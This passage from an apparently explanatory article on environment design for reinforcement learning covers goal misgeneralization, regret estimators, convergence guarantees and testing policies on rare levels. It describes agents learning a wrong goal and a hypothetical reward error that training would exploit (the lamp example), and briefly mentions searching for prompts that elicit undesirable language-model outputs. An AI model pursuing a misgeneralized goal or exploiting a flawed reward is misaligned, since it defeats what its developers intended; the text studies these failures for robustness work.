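Designers therefore don't need to know which wrong goal the agent might learn, but they need to let the relevant feature vary. Someone who adds an edit that moves the cheese has already considered that its position might matter. If the cheese is always in the corner because nobody thought to move it, the worst-case guarantee covers only mazes with the cheese in the corner, and a mouse that has learned to seek the corner satisfies it.

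Varying the goal's location over even part of each level can help. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. In a harsher test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept most of the cheese in the corner, placed a small share of it within a limited region nearby, and tested the mice with cheese anywhere. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the region, while the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases. The theorem doesn't guarantee success outside the region. When every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a different approach, in which the agent recognizes that a situation is unfamiliar and accepts a penalty to ask an expert.

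The reward also has to be right on the rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. In their grid worlds, the program has the cheese's location. Developers of more complex systems often have to learn the reward from data, and a learned reward is likely to be least accurate in situations that are rare in the data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low error on its own data and still produce a policy with large regret. They attribute this mainly to the distribution shifting as the policy improves.

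An adversary that selects levels adds another shift, possibly a worse one. Suppose the reward depends on a camera that detects when the mouse reaches the cheese, and in one maze in a thousand it misidentifies a yellow lamp as the cheese. Under domain randomization, the lamp affects one training maze in a thousand. In those mazes, a mouse that runs to the real cheese earns nothing but would have been rewarded for going to the lamp, so the measured regret is high and the adversary keeps them. By the time Robust PLR has used 200 million steps for training, it has scored about 3.1 million mazes. About 3,100 of these would contain the lamp, enough to fill three-quarters of its 4,096-maze buffer.

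The mouse would then reliably learn to run to lamps. By the theorem, it would be close to optimal on every level for the reward the camera measured. This example is an inference from how the method works, and none of these studies tested it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain on rare levels and look for behavior that is safe despite that uncertainty. Until then, a developer who trains this way has good reason to inspect the levels the adversary selects most often, which may reveal mistakes in the reward as well as in the policy.

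## Training that falls short of equilibrium: estimated regret and convergence

Even with the right reward, an adversary must measure regret to select the right levels, and Beukman and colleagues note that most methods only approximate it. Training also stops when the budget runs out, whether or not the policy and the adversary are near equilibrium. Ordinary training provides neither the exact regret nor the small, known margins that the bound V* + ε + δ assumes.

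### Two common estimates of regret

PAIRED uses a second agent to estimate regret, while replay methods such as Robust PLR usually use one of two scores based on the agent's own value network.

Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which an episode went better than predicted:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ), with δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

Here T is the length of the episode, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later surprises. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the predictions with the highest return the agent has ever had on the level:

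MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

Both can rank levels in the wrong order. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the best route on a level with an unreliable lift. Its return is 1.0 when the lift is quick and 0.6 when it is slow, each half the time. On a second, rare level the best return is 0.8, but the robot always fails and gets 0. For simplicity, each episode is a single step without discounting. The value network correctly predicts 0.8 on the lift level. On the rare level it may have learned to predict 0, or it may fail to distinguish the level from an ordinary one and predict 0.8.

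| | Lift level, mastered | Rare level, prediction 0 | Rare level, prediction 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| PVL | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| MaxMC | 0.20 | 0 | −0.80 |

On the lift level, the robot beats the prediction by 0.2 half the time, so PVL is 0.10. Its best return, 1.0, is 0.2 above the prediction, so MaxMC is 0.20. On the rare level, it never does better than predicted and has never had a return above 0. An adversary using either score would therefore keep presenting the lift level.

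One lucky success on the rare level would raise R_max to 0.8. If the network still predicted a value near 0, MaxMC would then be close to the true regret. Until the agent succeeds once, the problem won't show up in the score. ACCEL failed in the same way in Keys and Chests.

How much of the equilibrium bound survives such errors? Suppose the estimate is never more than o too high or u too low, and the adversary is within δ of its best reply according to the estimates. The true regret on any level is then at most its estimate plus u. That estimate is at most δ above the average estimate on the adversary's levels, which in turn is at most o above the true average there. So

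Regret(π, θ) ≤ V* + ε + δ + o + u for every level θ.

Errors of up to 0.05 in either direction would loosen the bound by only 0.10. In the robot's case, PVL is 0.10 too high on the lift level and 0.80 too low on the rare one, so the bound loosens by 0.90. This extension is an inference from the earlier proof, not a published theorem. A small average error isn't enough, because badly underestimating even one level makes u large.

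### What the estimates selected

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the two scores, MaxMC and PVL, on JaxNav, a simulated robot that steers around obstacles using laser range readings. They took the best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC and scored 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. If only success or failure counts, regret on a solvable level is the failure rate, so a good estimate should fall as the success rate rises. MaxMC instead rose slightly. PVL was weakly related to whether the agent solved a level only sometimes, but its values varied so much that levels the agent had mastered often scored just as high.

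Averaged over training, agents already solved levels in the PLR and ACCEL replay buffers 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the method and the score. They therefore had little left to learn from most of the levels chosen for their supposed regret.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network causes the problem, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its return well. That is plausible for JaxNav, but the lift example shows that the problem remains when outcomes are noisy, even if the prediction is perfect.

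The researchers also trained an agent with a nearly exact regret score, using the failure rate (1 − p for success rate p) and sampling only solvable levels. The agent matched the best method in the study, both on its worst levels and on a hand-designed test set. This is good evidence that the problem in JaxNav was the regret estimates and not regret itself, although training on exact regret can still stagnate in tasks with unavoidable guesses. When the researchers used the same score to select from all levels, the agent performed poorly, because an unsolvable level has a failure rate of 1 but a regret of 0.

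### Learnability, and why hopeless levels score zero

The best method in the study, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), selects levels by learnability instead of estimated regret. It runs the current policy on thousands of random levels, measures the success rate p on each, and keeps the levels with the highest learnability, p(1 − p). The agent trains on these, sometimes mixed with random levels, until the algorithm draws a new batch.

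Rutherford and colleagues explain the learnability score, p(1 − p), as an expected improvement. The agent needs a success to learn from, which happens with probability p, and it has 1 − p left to gain. Levels in the SFL buffer had an average success rate of 59% and an average learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. In the PLR and ACCEL buffers, average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02.

A solvable level that the agent never solves has the largest possible regret, so it violates the every-level criterion as badly as any level can. But its learnability is zero, the same as for a level the agent has mastered. Levels with success rates of 1% and 99% also have the same learnability, 0.0099, although their regrets are 0.99 and 0.01.

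In practice, the score is often zero for levels that are very hard but solvable. In the grid mazes, SFL ran the policy for 2,000 steps per level, which is only eight episodes if every episode fails at the 250-step limit. An agent that solves a maze 2% of the time would fail all eight episodes 85% of the time.

SFL must therefore rely on skills that transfer between levels. An agent that practises on mazes it sometimes solves may start to solve some that it could never solve before, which raises their scores. This seems to work when difficulty increases gradually, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn a level that needs a skill the easier levels never require.

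In JaxNav, the shape of the score matters less than one might expect. A score that peaked at a success rate of 60% did slightly better than the standard one, though one that peaked at 99% did poorly. Another score, which approximates regret, jumped to its maximum just above a success rate of zero and fell steadily from there. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but performed poorly in XLand-Minigrid, a large collection of grid tasks with varying rules.

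### Levels that turn out worse than expected

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) observes that PVL gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than its value network predicted, whereas on a hard level the agent is more likely to do worse than predicted. Its alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), takes the highest value the network predicted along the agent's path and subtracts the return the agent went on to achieve.

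If the environment is deterministic and the agent passes through a state whose true value is 0.8, then some policy can earn 0.8 on that level, so the best return is at least that high. An agent that reaches such a state and then runs out of time has therefore earned less than it could have. This argument requires true values, however, and a network that overestimates them would give an unsolvable maze a high score. To prevent this, MNA sets the score to zero on any level the agent has never solved.

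On the robot's rare level, a network that predicts 0.8 would give an MNA of 0.80 before this check, which is exactly the true regret, and 0 after it. The check filters out impossible levels by giving every level without a success a score of 0, as learnability does. But a level needs only one success to pass the check, and MNA can then rank it highly, whereas learnability stays near zero until successes become fairly common.

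The researchers trained eight agents with each method and measured how often the agents solved hand-designed test levels. The environments were ordinary mazes, the mazes with a key and a locked door, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes into place.

| Method and score | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
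| PLR, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Domain randomization | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

In the key mazes, changing only the score PLR uses to select levels raised its result from 3% to 84%. With PVL or MaxMC as the score, PLR did much worse there than domain randomization, which doesn't select levels at all. A poor estimate of regret can therefore be worse than none, because it steers training away from the levels that matter.

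In Sokoban, the ranking reverses for ACCEL, and MaxMC beats MNA by 30 percentage points. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since one unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the rest are hard. The researchers suggest that favoring difficult levels is less useful when nearly every solvable level is already difficult. If so, the best estimator depends on the mix of levels the generator produces, which a developer may not know in advance.

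The trained generator built for larger mazes also depends on the score. With MNA it reached 0.93 in the key mazes. With PVL or MaxMC it did no better than domain randomization and usually did worse, presumably because a generator that directly optimizes a flawed score will exploit its flaws. The generator clearly beat replay only on the larger training mazes. It scored 0.78 against 0.77 for PLR with MNA on mazes of 17 × 17 tiles, and 0.80 against 0.43 on mazes of 21 × 21. Training took about 26 hours per run, compared with 7 for PLR.

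### What a convergence proof guarantees

Even if regret could be computed exactly, training might not reach an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues analyze an agent that chooses from a finite list of policies. A learning algorithm instead adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps, and a step that improves the policy locally can lead away from the best one.

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove a convergence result for training of this kind. Their adversary assigns a probability yᵢ to each of N levels in a fixed buffer. Writing x for the network's parameters and sᵢ(x) for the agent's regret on level i, the problem is

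min over x of max over y of [ Σᵢ yᵢ sᵢ(x) + κ H(y) ]

H(y) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ is the entropy of the adversary's distribution. It is largest when all levels are equally likely, so the entropy term keeps the adversary from putting all its probability on one level. The term also makes the adversary's best reply to any policy unique, which the proof requires. In each iteration, the agent takes a small gradient step and the adversary takes a much larger one, so the adversary stays close to its best reply as the agent slowly changes.

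The proof requires:

- a finite number of levels, a maximum episode length and bounded rewards
- a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters and gives every action some minimum probability
- an adversary that gives every level at least a minimum probability ξ
- gradient estimates that are right on average, which for regret means knowing the best return on every level

Under these conditions, the algorithm finds a policy x* at which

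‖∇ₓ max over y of [ Σᵢ yᵢ sᵢ(x*) + κ H(y) ]‖ < ε.

The ε here limits a gradient, whereas in the earlier bound it limited how much return the agent could gain by switching to any other policy. At x*, no small change in the parameters helps the agent much, but a completely different policy might be far better, so x* may not be a global equilibrium.

The two meanings can differ widely even with one maze and one parameter, x. If the agent succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), its regret is 1 − p and the gradient has size p(1 − p), the same expression as learnability. At p = 0.01 the gradient is 0.0099, so the policy meets the condition for ε = 0.01 even though it fails 99% of the time. (The minimum action probability would change these figures only slightly.) A policy that succeeds 99% of the time also meets the condition, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the two training will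 produce.

The guarantee also applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last one. Monette and colleagues leave a guarantee for the last policy to future work.

The entropy term has a cost as well. Even if training solved the whole problem globally, the adversary could fall short of the highest regret by up to κ log N. With 4,000 levels and κ = 0.01, that makes δ as large as 0.083, and the minimum probability ξ adds to it. Lowering κ would shrink this margin but lengthen training, because the proven number of iterations is of order

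Δℓ³/(κ²ε²) + 2ℓ³/(κε⁴),

where Δ is the distance from the starting policy to the optimum and ℓ limits how sharply the gradient can change. Since ℓ is at least κ/ξ and ξ can't exceed 1/N, ℓ is at least 40 in this example. With ε = 0.01, the second term alone exceeds 10¹⁵. Real training may need far fewer iterations, as this is only an upper limit, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a run of ordinary length has converged.

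The version that Monette and colleagues tested departs from the theory by using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm instead of plain gradient steps, and usually by refreshing the buffer with new levels. It can also use learnability as the adversary's score, in which case the two players no longer have opposite goals and the proof doesn't apply. In XLand-Minigrid, the method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability. In ordinary mazes, with exact regret, it was clearly the most robust method on the hardest solvable levels. That agrees with the oracle experiment in JaxNav, but neither result shows that training had reached an equilibrium.

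### Checking a trained policy on rare levels

If training can't certify its own result, a developer has to test the finished policy. The simplest way is to draw levels at random and count failures, where a failure might mean regret above ε. Suppose failures occur on a fraction f of levels. The chance of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − f)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than f, this chance must be at most 0.05:

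(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f.

For f = 0.0001, the developer needs about 30,000 levels with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. Deciding whether a level counts as a failure can take many episodes and an estimate of the best return.

A perfect score on 30,000 levels shows that failures are rare under the test distribution, but it doesn't guarantee success on any particular unseen level. The robust criterion covers every level in the support, including mazes with two parallel single-gap walls, which random placement produces about once in 40 billion draws. A tester would need to draw about 120 billion random mazes to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

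Someone who already suspects that such walls cause trouble can build test mazes that contain them. About 300 of these mazes without a failure would put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for mazes of this kind. When a suspicious feature has few possible values, it is better to test them all, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with the 122 positions of the cheese. Neither approach detects failures on a kind of level that nobody has thought of.

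Rutherford and colleagues proposed testing an agent on the levels where it performs worst. They draw 10,000 random solvable levels, run the policy for ten episodes on each, and select the worst 1%, or some other fraction. They then run the policy again on the selected levels and report its average success. This resembles conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes.

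The second run matters because the first selects levels where the agent was unlucky as well as levels where it is weak. If an agent succeeded 90% of the time on every level, its worst 100 levels after ten episodes each would show a success rate of about 58%. Running those levels again would bring the figure back to about 90%. The second run may still slightly overstate the agent's performance on its worst levels, since the 100 levels with the lowest scores over ten episodes aren't always the 100 where its true success rate is lowest.

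Worst-fraction scores reveal differences that averages hide. In JaxNav, all the methods had similar success over the full set of levels, but SFL was clearly better on the worst ones. In ordinary mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed test, but SFL again led on the worst levels. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure in a setting where an algorithm chooses both the task and the level, such as fetching a key in a randomly generated building. Most random pairs of task and level were impossible, and agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. ACCEL and Robust PLR had similar averages, but ACCEL did better on the worst fraction.

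The measure lies between the average criterion and the every-level one. Suppose average regret over the worst fraction w of draws is at most ε. A level of probability p, with p no larger than w, makes up a share p/w of that fraction, so

Regret(π, θ) ≤ wε/p.

This limit equals the average criterion's limit of ε/p when w = 1, and falls to ε when w = p. If ε = 0.02 and the worst fraction is 1%, a level with probability 0.001 can have a regret of at most 0.20, whereas the average criterion would allow complete failure on it. For a level with probability 0.0001, the worst-fraction score also allows complete failure, and a sample of 10,000 would miss the level 37% of the time.

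Adversarial search can find levels that random draws almost never produce. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, which searches for football situations that the trained policy TiZero handles badly. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position, repeatedly alters stored situations, and keeps those with higher regret against a reference policy. Keeping separate entries for different cells and reference policies stops the search from returning many copies of one weakness. The thesis also uses evolutionary search to find varied prompts that elicit undesirable outputs from language models.

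Testing on a random sample of levels can show that failures are uncommon, but not that none exist. If an adversarial search finds a level with a regret of 0.60, then the worst-case regret is at least 0.60, apart from sampling error, even if the reference policy is far from optimal. The search doesn't show how often such levels occur. If it finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. A developer who trains with ACCEL and then tests with the same small edits and the same estimate of regret is likely to miss the levels that training missed.
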